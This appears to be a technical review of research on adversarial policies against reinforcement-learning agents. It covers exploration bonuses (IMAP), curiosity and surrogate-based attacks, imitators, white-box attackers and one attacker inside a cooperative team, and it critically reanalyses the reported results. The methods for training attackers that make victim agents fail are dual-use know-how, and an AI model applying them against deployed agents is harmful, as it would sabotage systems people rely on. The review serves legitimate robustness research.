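An attacker that spreads its visits over the same hundred positions in every batch scores well on state coverage but gains little from policy coverage, because it already visited those positions under earlier policies.

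In a game with two robots, both coverage bonuses have one part for the attacker's states, weighted by 1 − ξ, and one for the victim's, weighted by ξ.

The risk bonus rewards the attacker for luring the victim towards a particular state s*:

J_R = −Σₛ d(s) × ‖s_victim − s*‖

Zheng and colleagues used the victim's starting state as s*. A runner that stays close to where it started has clearly failed, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything else about the victim's weaknesses.

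The divergence bonus concerns only the attacker's own behaviour:

J_D = Σₛ d(s) × KL(π(· | s), m(· | s))

Here m is a network that learns to imitate the attacker's past policies, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The attacker gets this bonus for acting differently from before, whether or not the victim reacts.

### Estimating how rare a state is

A robot's state is a long list of positions and velocities, up to 378 numbers in these experiments, so counting visits is useless. IMAP instead measures how crowded the surroundings of a state are. It looks up the K-th nearest state in a record of past play and estimates

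d(s) ≈ 1 / ‖s − s_K‖

If many recorded states are close to s, the distance is small and the estimated density is high. For state coverage, the program searches only the latest batch of play, and for policy coverage it searches all play since training began. Zheng and colleagues preferred this method to random network distillation because a predictor network can forget old states while it trains on new ones, which makes the old states look novel again.

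PPO needs a reward for each step, but entropy is a property of the whole distribution. IMAP therefore uses the gradient of the bonus as the reward, which measures how much J_bonus would rise if the attacker spent slightly more time in state s. For state coverage, this gradient is −ln d(s) − 1, so apart from a constant, the reward for each state is the logarithm of its distance to its K-th nearest neighbour.

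Suppose the K-th nearest neighbour in the latest batch is 2 units away for one state and 0.1 units away for another. The first state's bonus is then larger by ln(2/0.1), or about 3.0. If an earlier policy often went near the first state, its K-th neighbour in the full record might be only 0.2 units away, while the second state's is still 0.1 units away. Under policy coverage, the first state's bonus would then be larger by only ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.7.

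In a space of n dimensions, density falls with the n-th power of the distance. The logarithm turns that power into a factor of n, which scales the bonus without changing the ranking of states.

### Reducing the bonus when it distracts the attacker

An attacker can collect a large bonus without harming the victim. Zheng and colleagues saw this in tasks with sparse rewards, and they added a step they call bias reduction. It requires each new policy to attack at least as well as the previous one, and a multiplier λ enforces this requirement:

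τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

λ_new = λ_old − η × (change in attack success)

At the start λ is 0, so the bonus is at its full strength, τ = 1. If attack success then falls from 40% to 30% and η is 5, λ rises to 0.5 and τ drops to 0.67. With η = 50, τ would drop to 0.17.

Zheng and colleagues describe λ as growing over the course of training, so that the attacker first explores and later concentrates on winning. Their update rule doesn't quite do this. Because λ may not go below zero, the updates add up to

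λ = η × (best attack success so far − current attack success)

The bonus therefore weakens only while the attacker is performing worse than its previous best. An attacker that improves steadily or settles at its best level keeps the full bonus to the end of training. The rule can help an attacker recover when its performance drops, but unlike exact potential-based shaping, it does not guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. An unlucky batch of games can also weaken the bonus, because the rule cannot distinguish it from a real decline.

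### Tests that alter the victim's observations

Zheng and colleagues ran most of their tests on tasks with a single robot, where the attacker makes small changes to what the victim observes instead of controlling a second robot. Their baseline was the learned attacker from Zhang and colleagues (2021), which they retrained on the same reversed success signal.

In nine of the tasks, the victim gets a reward only for reaching a goal. Without an attack, it earned 0.97 on average. The table gives its average reward under attack in five of these tasks, over 1,000 episodes each. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Zheng and colleagues tried bias reduction with all four bonuses, and the last column gives the best result.

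| Task | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best with bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker (SparseWalker2d) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | **−0.04** | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.30 | 0.17 | **0.04** | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | **0.23** | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Four-legged robot in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | **0.22** |
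| Robot arm reaching for a target | 0.31 | **−0.10** | **−0.10** | 0.73 | 0.51 | **−0.10** |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The bonuses helped most clearly against the walker. With the risk bonus, the attacker stopped the walker almost every time after 0.5 million training steps, while the attacker without a bonus had barely learned anything after the full 5 million. Against the humanoid, the attacker with the policy coverage bonus reduced the victim's reward to 0.4 within 2.5 million steps. Without a bonus, the victim's reward was still 0.88 after 5 million.

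The risk bonus is also the clearest failure. On average it did worse than no bonus, and it left the half-cheetah and the humanoid practically unharmed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it suits robots that fall over easily, like the walker. An engineer who doesn't know which bonus suits a victim has to try several, which uses up some of the samples a bonus saves. Running all four bonuses for 0.5 million steps each would still take less than half of the 5 million allowed, but the engineer would have to know to stop that early. Trying every bonus with and without bias reduction takes eight times as many samples as a single run, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it only to someone who needs the strongest possible attack.

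The average of 0.21 in the last column makes bias reduction look better than it was. It is calculated from the best of four attackers on each task, whereas the other averages use the same bonus for every task. Picking the best bonus for each task without bias reduction gives an average of 0.11. Most of the difference comes from the walker, where the best result with bias reduction was 0.80. Bias reduction did help some attackers that a bonus had distracted. In the four rooms, for example, it improved the risk attacker's result from 0.74 to 0.22.

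The same kind of selection affects the other four tasks, in which the victim earns reward for as long as it keeps running. Zheng and colleagues attacked 22 victims in these tasks, 18 of which had trained with some defence. The best of the four bonuses beat the baseline on 15 victims, tied on three and lost on four, so it won 79% of the 19 cases without a tie. If the baseline attacker and the four with bonuses differed only by luck, one of the four would come first 80% of the time.

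Policy coverage alone gives better evidence. It beat the baseline on 13 victims and did worse on 7. Its largest win was 855 points of victim reward, and no loss exceeded 70. On average, it reduced the victim's reward by 12% more than the baseline for two robot types and by less than 2% more for the other two. The risk bonus did worse than the baseline for all four.

The baseline attacker, which has no exploration bonus, also achieves much of IMAP's main result against WocaR, a defence that trains the victim to do well in an estimated worst case. IMAP's best attackers reduced the reward of WocaR victims by 54%, 34% and 38% on three robots, while the baseline reduced it by 49%, 31% and 29%.

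### Two games between humanoids

For the games, Zheng and colleagues used policy coverage with bias reduction and compared it with their own rerun of Gleave and colleagues' original attack. The attack's success rate rose from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many training runs they used to get these figures.

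The gain in Kick and Defend is harder to interpret. The rerun of the original attack did barely better than the random and motionless goalies in the original experiments, and IMAP's 57% is far below the 93% that the original attack first reached. Zheng and colleagues may have attacked a different one of the three public kickers, but they still compared IMAP with an unusually weak version of the original attack.

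In You Shall Not Pass, the IMAP attacker moved to intercept the runner and made it fall, whereas the rerun attacker collapsed on the ground, as the original one had. Blocking the runner is a more direct attack, so PPO may assign credit for it more easily. It is also closer to ordinary good play. Zheng and colleagues did not test the IMAP attacker against a runner that cannot see its opponent, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from confusing the runner's network.

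In an ablation, the attack worked well with ξ at 0.5 or 1. With ξ at 0, which leaves only the part of the bonus for the attacker's own states, success fell to about 60%, the same as with no bonus. Zheng and colleagues credit the attacker's part, but in their formula it is the victim's part that disappears when ξ is 0. Putting the victim into new states therefore seems to be the exploration that helps. Chen and colleagues also rewarded this kind of exploration in CuDA2, where they measured novelty only from the victims' positions.

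### Novelty in what matters to the victim

A new state isn't always useful. If a blocker moves a finger in a new way, the state is unfamiliar, but the runner's chance of winning stays the same. In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to reward only novelty relevant to how well the victim is doing.

Gong and colleagues trained a surrogate network to predict the victim's return from each state, as a critic does for the attacker's return. The layer just before the network's output produces 256 numbers, written φ(s), which summarize the information the network uses to predict the victim's return. They fed these numbers, instead of the raw observation, into random network distillation.

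Two states that differ only in details that don't affect the victim's prospects should have similar values of φ, so moving between them gives little bonus. This works only after the victim has lost some games, because until then nothing trains φ to separate dangerous states from safe ones. Because φ keeps changing as the surrogate learns, a familiar state can also look new again.

The attack also adopts an objective from *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which trained an attacker to increase its own return and reduce the victim's at the same time. Both methods require access to the victim's rewards as well as the ability to play against the victim. Gong and colleagues argue that this reward information is usually public, which is reasonable for wins and losses but less so for a private training reward. The attacker estimates the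 victim's value function, so the method does not need to be given that function, contrary to an objection from Zheng and colleagues. However, the estimate requires the victim's rewards, which IMAP does not need.

Gong and colleagues used the method of Guo and colleagues as their baseline. To find out whether the surrogate helped, they also tested a version that computed the bonus from raw observations. They trained each attacker five times, for 20 million steps in the robot games and 1.5 million in StarCraft II. These are the average win rates:

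| Game | No bonus | Bonus from raw observations | Bonus from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 44% | 46% |
| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run to Goal Ants | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

In the two humanoid games where the bonus clearly helped, about half or more of the gain came from using the surrogate. The largest improvement was in Run to Goal Ants, where two four-legged robots race to a finish line. Earlier attackers had almost always failed against ants, so a 27% win rate is a real advance, though an ordinary opponent won 42% of 100 games against the same victim. Gong and colleagues also set the strength of the bonus separately for each game. The baseline has no such setting, so this may have given their method a small advantage.

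Gong and colleagues then tested their best attackers against victims that could not see their opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the baseline attacker raised the runner's win rate from 28% to 99%, while hiding the attacker trained with the bonus raised it only from 18% to 40%. The bonus-trained attacker still won 60% of games against a blind runner, so much of its success cannot have come from what the runner saw. They conclude that their attack is harder to defend against. This result and IMAP's interception also suggest that attackers in this game do better when exploration leads them to physically obstruct the runner. But in Kick and Defend, hiding the attacker raised the kicker's rate of wins and draws from 16% to 90%, so the attack in that game still depended on the kicker seeing the attacker.

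In a later method for testing self-driving cars, the attacker drives another vehicle in traffic. The method combines the same two parts: a surrogate network that estimates the tested car's value function, and a curiosity bonus that keeps the attacker from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly.

### Comparing success in You Shall Not Pass

You Shall Not Pass has become the usual test for attacks of this kind. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) also used it in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test an attacker that predicts the victim's next action. The table shows the success rates in all five papers, including each team's reruns of earlier attacks.

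| Attack | Who trained it | Success rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gleave and colleagues | 86% | Best of five runs |
| Original | Wu and colleagues | about 50% | Average of eight runs |
| Original | Guo and colleagues | about 50% | Average over runs |
| Original | Zheng and colleagues | 60% | Number of runs not reported |
| Predicting the victim's action | Wu and colleagues | 60% | Average of eight runs |
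| Raising own return, reducing victim's | Guo and colleagues | 73% | Highest average during training |
| Raising own return, reducing victim's | Gong and colleagues | 66% | Highest average of five runs during training |
| The same with a curiosity bonus | Gong and colleagues | 76% | Highest average of five runs during training |
| IMAP | Zheng and colleagues | 84% | Number of runs not reported |

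The original attack appears four times, with results between about 50% and 86%. Different victims are an unlikely explanation, because only one trained runner for this game is public. Chance variation in the final 1,000 games is too small to explain the gap. Too little training doesn't explain it either, because Guo and colleagues trained for 35 million steps, compared with 20 million in the original, and still got only about 50%. Gleave and colleagues also hadn't tuned PPO's settings to this game, as they ran their search on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans.

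Selection probably explains a good part of the difference. Wu and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the choice of initial states. They averaged eight runs with randomly varied initial states, whereas Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For a mean of 50–60% to produce a best run of 86%, the standard deviation would have to be 22 to 31 percentage points.

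That spread is much wider than the effect of selecting the best attacker in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Their best attacker won 82 of 100 games when the average was 76%, and the best baseline attacker won 72 when the average was 66%, a difference of about six points in each case. The original attack seems less consistent, since both Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that its results varied more between runs than those of their own methods. The replication mentioned earlier, which won 71% of games, also falls between the extremes. But unless most runs of the original attack end near 50% and a few do far better, differences in software or settings must account for some of the gap.

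These differences affect how to interpret IMAP's 84%. Zheng and colleagues call it the state of the art and compare it with the 60% and 76% that the other teams published, but those are averages, and the original 86% is higher. If 84% is the average of several runs, the bonus makes a typical attacker about as good as the best of five trained without it, which would save a lot of training. If 84% is itself the best of several runs, IMAP has not improved on the original result.

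Comparisons within one paper avoid some of these problems, since a single team trains both attackers on the same victim. IMAP gained 24 percentage points over the original attack, Guo and colleagues about 23, and Wu and colleagues about 10. Gong and colleagues gained 10 over a stronger baseline. These gains may still be overstated, because teams tend to get worse results from a rival's method than its inventors did. The method of Guo and colleagues fell from 73% to 66% when Gong and colleagues reran it, though the rerun used 20 million training steps instead of 35 million.

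## Predicting the victim's next move

Exploration bonuses help an attacker reach useful situations, but the attacker still has to work out from wins and losses which of its actions the victim reacted to. Because the victim reacts at every step of every game, several attacks train a network to predict these reactions. This gives the attacker something to learn from before it has won a game.

Wu and colleagues rewarded their attacker for actions that should change what the victim does next. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) instead gave the attacker a prediction of the victim's action as an extra input. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) let its attackers read the victim's network directly, and the best of them did as well after 5 million training steps as a black-box attacker did after 50 million.

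### A surrogate for the victim

The attacker of Wu and colleagues has no access to the victim's weights, but it can record the victim's observations as well as its actions. This is more than Gleave and colleagues' attacker had. Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable because both players observe the same game. They train two networks:

- **F**, a surrogate model, predicts the victim's action from its observation.
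- **H** predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' current actions.

Let oₜ be the victim's observation at step t, vₜ its action and aₜ the attacker's action. After each batch of games against the frozen victim, F and H train on the recorded steps. The program then asks what would have happened if the attacker had chosen a slightly different action, a′, in each step. H predicts what the victim would have observed next, and F predicts how it would have responded. The attacker's training objective includes the term

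L_dev = ‖F(H(oₜ, vₜ, a′)) − vₜ₊₁‖₁ − ‖H(oₜ, vₜ, a′) − oₜ₊₁‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The left part is the predicted change in the victim's action, and the right part is the predicted change in its observation. Suppose a victim with two joints responded with (0.2, −0.1) in the recorded game. If the attacker had held its arm lower, the networks predict a response of (0.6, −0.3) and a total change of 0.1 in the observation. L_dev is then 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

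Wu and colleagues subtract the change in the observation because a very different action in nearly the same situation is probably a mistake. Self-play should have taught the victim a nearly optimal action for each situation, and the best action should hardly change if the situation hardly changes.

This term makes credit assignment easier because it is differentiable. The program can calculate how a small change in a′ would affect the output of H, and how that would affect the output of F. The attacker therefore learns which way to adjust its action at each step without trying alternatives in the game. An ordinary policy gradient has to estimate the same effect from noisy returns.

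### Weighting the term by the victim's attention

Changing the attacker's action is pointless when the victim is ignoring it. Wu and colleagues therefore weight L_dev at each step by how much the victim's action seems to depend on the attacker. They measure this with a saliency method, a technique for estimating which inputs a neural network relies on:

1. The program computes the gradient of F with respect to each number in the victim's observation. A large gradient means that a small change in that number would change the predicted action a lot.
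2. It multiplies the observation by these gradients and sets every number that does not describe the attacker to zero.
3. It feeds the result into F and measures the largest difference, I, from the action F predicts for the full observation.
4. It sets the weight to λ = 1 / (1 + I), and then rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

If the part of the observation that describes the attacker is enough to reproduce the victim's action, I is small and the weight is large. Before rescaling, I = 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8, and I = 3 gives 0.25. This measure is rough because F's training data includes no observations that are mostly zeros.

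The attacker's policy maximizes the average over all recorded steps of

L_PPO + λₜ × L_dev

where L_PPO is the usual PPO objective, based on the attacker's reward for winning. The attacker still learns from wins and losses, and the extra term gives it an additional signal in the meantime.

### Results in two games

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in You Shall Not Pass and in a simulated version of Pong, where they trained the victim themselves by self-play. They compared it with the original attack, which uses PPO alone, and averaged eight runs of each method.

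| Game | Final win rate, PPO alone | Final win rate, with prediction | Steps to reach 50%, PPO alone | Steps to reach 50%, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | about 50% | about 60% | 20 million | 11 million |
| Pong | about 90% | about 100% | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

When Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate F with the victim's real network, the win rates stayed about the same in both games, so F does not have to be perfect to give the attacker a useful direction.

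### Why a changed action may do no harm

The main objection to this method is that a large change in the victim's action need not make the victim fail. The humanoid runner's action consists of 17 numbers, one for each motorized joint. Suppose the attacker can either change six arm commands by 0.3 each or change one knee command by 0.5. With the arm changes, the runner keeps running with its arms in an odd position, but the knee change makes it fall. L_dev is 1.8 for the harmless change and 0.5 for the harmful one.

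The comparison with vₜ₊₁ is also a problem because Wu and colleagues treat vₜ₊₁ as the victim's optimal action, when it is only what the victim did in the last batch of games. Once the attack begins to work, some of those actions are already mistakes, so rewarding the attacker for changing them could help the victim recover.

Two of Wu and colleagues' tests support the objection. With a constant weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the attacker won about 50% of games in You Shall Not Pass, no more than with PPO alone. With random importance scores in place of the saliency method, it won about 40%. Rewarding deviation at arbitrary moments therefore either made no difference or lowered the win rate. The random scores are the better comparison, because the constants were much smaller than many of the weights the saliency method can produce.

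They answer that timing makes deviation useful. All three saliency methods they tried gave a win rate of about 60%, and the win-or-loss reward remains in the objective to penalize changes that don't help. This answer is only partial, because the weight measures whether the victim is reacting to the attacker, and a victim can react strongly without being in danger.

Three of the four authors then worked on Guo and colleagues' method, which drops the indirect measure and trains the attacker to reduce the victim's expected return. This answers the objection, but the attacker again has to learn which of its actions affected the victim's reward.

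Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the deviation measure and restricted it to critical states, where a wrong action by the victim is costly. To find these states, they train another network, M, which decides in each state whether to leave the victim's action alone (M = 1) or replace it with a random one (M = 0). M learns to reduce the victim's return as much as possible while replacing only a limited number of actions. It therefore has to choose the moments when a random action does the most damage. The attacker's extra reward is

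(ΔA − ΔO) × (1 − M)

where ΔA and ΔO are the deviations in the victim's action and observation, estimated with networks like F and H. The reward is zero outside the critical states. In the runner's case, M might replace actions while the runner is balancing on one foot but leave them alone when both feet are on the ground.

This is a better answer to the objection than the attention weight, because it considers how much damage a mistake would do. It still doesn't guarantee damage, because a random action may be disastrous in a state where the action the attacker causes is harmless. Training M also seems to require games in which the program overrides the victim's actions, although Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker that can't override them.

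Jiang and colleagues also use the deviation differently from Wu and colleagues, which may matter. They add it to the reward that PPO receives for games already played. If the formula uses the action the attacker took in those games, ΔA is the error in predicting the victim's action. The attacker then gets a reward whenever the surrogate predicts the victim's action wrongly at a critical moment, which is closer to a curiosity bonus than to a calculation of what another action would have caused.

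Jiang and colleagues also use language models to write the attacker's main reward function. For wrestling humanoids, for example, the function can penalize tilting and give bonuses for destabilizing the victim. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks in several games, but those results combine the language-model rewards with the critical states, so they do not isolate the effect of the critical states.

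### An imitator that advises the attacker

Bui and colleagues avoid the objection by not rewarding deviation. Their attacker receives a prediction of the victim's current action and learns how to use it from the results of its games. They keep the objective of Guo and colleagues, so the attacker maximizes its own reward minus the victim's.

The prediction comes from an imitator that trains alongside the attacker. They use generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's actions from the imitator's. Its output D is close to 1 for actions that look like the victim's. The imitator gets a reward of log D, so it learns to choose actions that the discriminator attributes to the victim. In each round of training:

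1. The attacker plays a batch of games against the frozen victim. At each step the imitator proposes an action from the same state, and the attacker's policy receives both the state and this proposal.
2. The game carries out the real victim's action and ignores the imitator's.
3. The discriminator and the imitator train on the recorded states and actions.
4. The attacker's policy trains on the results of the games with PPO.

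The imitator predicts the victim's next move from a state the attacker already receives, so in principle the prediction gives the attacker no new information. Without it, though, the attacker would have to learn the victim's habits from rewards, whereas the imitator learns from an example of the victim's behaviour at every step.

An "enhanced" imitator also receives the negative of the attacker's reward. Bui and colleagues added this term because the imitator has few examples early in training, and a competent victim can be expected to choose actions that hurt the attacker. Their published pseudocode may not have the intended effect. The game ignores the imitator's action, so the imitator can influence the attacker's reward only through the advice it gives, and the extra term would train it to give bad advice.

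### What the convergence result assumes

The imitator has to learn from a moving target. As the attacker changes, it leads the victim into different situations, so the imitator's training data change too. Bui and colleagues proved a bound for an imitator trained against one attacker policy, π, and then used with the attacker's final policy, π*. The difference between its score on the imitation objective and the best possible score is at most

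2K × maxₛ √KL(π(· | s), π*(· | s))

where KL measures how much the two policies differ in state s, and

K = γ√(2 ln 2) × [r_max − ln(D_min × (1 − D_max))] / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward, and D_min and D_max are the limits of the discriminator's output. As π approaches π*, the bound shrinks to zero.

The result assumes that the victim is frozen and that the imitator and discriminator are optimal against π. The discriminator's output must stay away from 0 and 1, or K becomes infinite. The two attacker policies must also be close in every state, even rare ones. Bui and colleagues did not prove that the attacker's policy converges, or that a good imitator leads to a successful attack.

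The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and discriminator outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, K is about 65,000. Even if the KL divergence between the policies is only 0.0001, the bound is about 1,300. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the objective can vary by only about 640, leaving out a term for randomness. The theorem shows that the imitator's error disappears in the limit, but gives little information about its accuracy during training.

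A similar bound applies when the victim differs slightly from the one the attacker trained against. Bui and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why a large difference makes the attack fail. An attacker that trains against a victim that always plays rock learns to play paper, and then loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

### Experimental gains from the imitator

Bui and colleagues trained their attackers for 35 million steps and tested each over 1,000 games. The table gives the percentage of games the attacker won, with the percentage won or drawn in brackets.

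| Game | Original attack | Guo and colleagues | Imitator | Enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 85 (86) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 58 (58) | 67 (67) |
| Sumo Humans | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 73 (88) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The imitator is best compared with Guo and colleagues' method, because both use the same objective. The imitator doubled the attacker's wins in Sumo Humans, helped a little in Kick and Defend, and did not help in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the victim can easily force a draw by dropping to the ground before the attacker touches it, and all the attackers trained with the newer objective settled for draws.

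Differences of a few points mean little here. In the conference version, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), the training curves for the two imitators in You Shall Not Pass end at 67% and 74%, compared with 58% and 67% in the final test. The gain in Sumo Humans is much too large to come from such variation within a run, though Bui and colleagues do not report how many attackers they trained for each result.

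They also tested whether the attackers use the imitator's predictions by hiding the victim from each attacker but letting the imitator keep predicting. In Sumo Humans, the win rate of Guo and colleagues' attacker fell from 36% to 1%, while that of the attacker with the basic imitator fell only from 73% to 69%. The predictions clearly made up for much of the information the attacker lost. In You Shall Not Pass, however, the attacker without an imitator still won 65% of games, down from 68%, so it hardly needed to see the victim.

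In Kick and Defend, all ten percentages for the five opponents are identical with and without the victim hidden. Separate sets of 1,000 games would almost never agree so closely, so this row may be a copying error.

### Reading the victim's network

An engineer who has the victim's network doesn't need to predict its behaviour from outside. Casper and colleagues gave an attacker up to three kinds of information from this network at every step:

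- **The victim's action probabilities** tell the attacker what the victim is about to do.
- **The victim's value estimate** is the return the victim expects. With a reversed reward, the attacker's expected return is roughly the negative of this number, so its critic doesn't have to learn the value of every situation from scratch.
- **The victim's latent activations**, the numbers in an inner layer, show how its network represents the situation.

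The value estimate is especially relevant to credit assignment. If the victim's estimate drops as its position worsens, the attacker can learn of the change many steps before the victim concedes a goal. But the estimate can be wrong. The KataGo networks rated their positions as almost certain wins until just before the capture, so their value estimates would have helped an attacker little in those games.

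Casper and colleagues tested the attack in Google Research Football, where each agent controls a team of 11 players. An agent gets 1 point for scoring a goal, loses 1 for conceding one, and gets 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four types of attacker against every victim, also for 50 million steps. They measured performance in net points per game.

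| What the attacker reads | Early learning | Final performance | p-value against black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities and value | Faster than black-box | Better than black-box | 0.006 |
| Latent activations | After 5 million steps, equals black-box at 50 million | Better than black-box | 0.00001 |
| All three | After 5 million steps, equals black-box at 50 million | Better than black-box | 0.00002 |

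This result covers 20 victims, so it is stronger evidence than most experiments on adversarial policies provide. But some of the advantage probably comes from having information about the victim's move in advance. The attacker receives the victim's action probabilities before choosing its own action, although the players are supposed to move at the same time. Casper and colleagues had also trained the victims to act fairly predictably. The latent activations come from the layer that produces the action, so they contain information about the victim's next move too.

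Such an attacker needs live access to the victim's network during the game, so it may win in ways that an ordinary opponent cannot. Casper and colleagues regard the method mainly as a tool for developers, who have this access and can use it to find flaws before anyone else does. A developer would still have to check whether an opponent without this access could exploit a flaw.

The benefit was smaller in a test where the attacker altered the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, to make it produce toxic text. Attackers that could also read the activations learned faster, but after 150,000 steps they did no better than those that couldn't.

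Using such attackers to make victims more robust has had mixed results. An earlier version of *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman) reported a benefit on two simulated robots, based on the best 20 of 40 trained agents of each type. The later version included tests on one of these robots and reported no clear benefit.

### The cost of prediction

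Wu and colleagues' surrogates need no extra games because they train on the same steps as the attacker. The attack reached a 50% win rate in 45% fewer steps in You Shall Not Pass and 23% fewer in Pong. The extra computation is also modest. In You Shall Not Pass, F and H together have about 73,000 weights, slightly more than the 67,000 in the victim's policy network, and the program also has to compute the saliency scores at every step. Wu and colleagues do not report running times, so the saving in computation is less certain than the saving in games.

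Choosing the settings can take many more training steps than it saves. In You Shall Not Pass, the attack did worse than PPO alone when Wu and colleagues measured differences with the usual Euclidean distance, though this measure worked well in Pong. They compared three distance measures, which takes 480 million steps with eight runs of 20 million steps for each. If the attack saves 9 million steps per attacker, an engineer would have to train about 53 attackers to make up for the comparison. An engineer who reuses their settings can skip it, but the difference between the two games suggests that a new game may need a new comparison.

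Jiang and colleagues' attack adds a search for a reward function. The program briefly trains an attacker on each candidate reward, picks the best and prompts a language model for new candidates. Five rounds of five candidates, at a million steps per candidate, would use 25 million steps before the main training begins. A fair comparison would give the baseline attacker the same number of extra steps.

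Bui and colleagues' method needs no extra games if the program follows their pseudocode, but the program must also train an imitator and a discriminator. In their main description, the imitator plays its own games against the attacker, which would require more steps. Casper and colleagues' method saves the most, 45 million steps out of 50 million. It only requires the program to run the victim's network for the attacker at each step, but it needs the most access to the victim. Casper and colleagues suggest next training a model of the victim from black-box play, which would combine their approach with a surrogate like F.

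All these predictions cover at most one step. If the attacker makes the victim stumble at step 50 and the victim falls at step 100, PPO still has to link the fall to the action that caused the stumble. An attacker could chain predictions to look further ahead, but the errors build up. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the first 20 are all right only 36% of the time. The KataGo attacker could search many moves ahead because the rules of Go determine the next position exactly, so it only had to predict the victim's replies. In the robot games, the attacker would have to predict the physics as well.

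Most recent attacks on "world models", networks that predict how an environment will develop, target victims that contain such a model. One example is *CIVA*, the attack by Wang and colleagues that follows the victim's value estimate. *WMAttack* (2026) searches for changes to the observations of a frozen victim of this kind. These changes can affect the victim's long-term behaviour only through its observation encoder, world model and policy. The path to the victim's reward is therefore indirect here too, even though the attacker changes the victim's observations and does not have to act in the game.

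## One attacker inside a cooperating team

The attackers that predicted a victim's next move mostly faced one victim. In a team, each victim also reacts to its teammates, so it is harder to tell what the attacker caused. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced one team member with an attacker. They rewarded it for the harm it did and for steering its teammates towards harmful actions. The method, AMI, is named after the social psychology term for a minority winning over a majority. It was the strongest attack in 10 of 12 simulated tasks and also worked on ten physical robots.

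### The attacker's place in the team

Li and colleagues froze the victims and replaced the first agent of each team with the attacker. This leaves the team one member short, unlike in CuDA2, where the traitors joined a complete team. The attacker has no access to the victims' weights or rewards and cannot alter what they observe. During training in a simulator it can use the full state of the game, but afterwards it acts only on its own observations.

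The victims' reward is unavailable, so the attacker has its own task reward, r, which is roughly the reverse of theirs. In StarCraft, r rises when the victims' side takes losses and falls when the enemy does. In tasks where several agents each control part of one simulated robot, r is higher when the robot runs more slowly. In a task where robots have to gather, r is the distance between them. Training an attacker on r alone applies the basic attack of Gleave and colleagues to a team.

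### Splitting mutual information in two

AMI's measure of influence starts from mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let a be the attacker's action at one step and v′ a victim's action at the next. All the probabilities below are for a given state and given current actions of the victims. The definition is

I(a; v′) = Σ p(a, v′) × log [ p(a, v′) / (p(a) × p(v′)) ]

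Since p(a, v′) = p(a) × p(v′ | a), the factor p(a) cancels inside the logarithm:

I(a; v′) = Σ p(a, v′) × log p(v′ | a) − Σ p(a, v′) × log p(v′)

The first sum is the negative of H(v′ | a), the entropy that remains in the victim's action once the attacker's action is known. In the second, summing over a leaves Σ p(v′) × log p(v′), which is −H(v′). Therefore

I(a; v′) = H(v′) − H(v′ | a)

An attacker can raise this quantity by making the victim less predictable overall, or by making it more predictable to someone who knows what the attacker did. Li and colleagues argue that the second way is easier, because the victim's network is fixed while the attacker can freely change its own behaviour. The attacker therefore adapts its actions until they match the victim's well, which makes it conform to the team and do little harm.

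In this example, each player has two actions, and entropies are in bits. The victim always shoots at the enemy if the attacker holds formation. If the attacker leaves, the victim shoots half the time and retreats the other half.

| How often the attacker leaves | How often the victim shoots | H(v′) | H(v′) given the attacker's action | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
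| 40% of the time | 80% | 0.72 | 0.40 | **0.32** |
| Always | 50% | **1.00** | 1.00 | 0 |

An attacker that maximizes mutual information leaves formation 40% of the time, and the victim still shoots 80% of the time. If the attacker maximizes H(v′) alone, it always leaves, and the victim shoots only half the time. AMI therefore drops the second term of the mutual information and keeps H(v′).

But H(v′) rewards unpredictability, which is not the same as harm. Suppose the victim retreated every time the attacker left. The attacker would do the most damage by always leaving, but H(v′) would then be zero. It would be highest if the attacker left half the time. To deal with this, Li and colleagues rewrote the entropy as

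H(v′) = log n − KL(p(v′), uniform)

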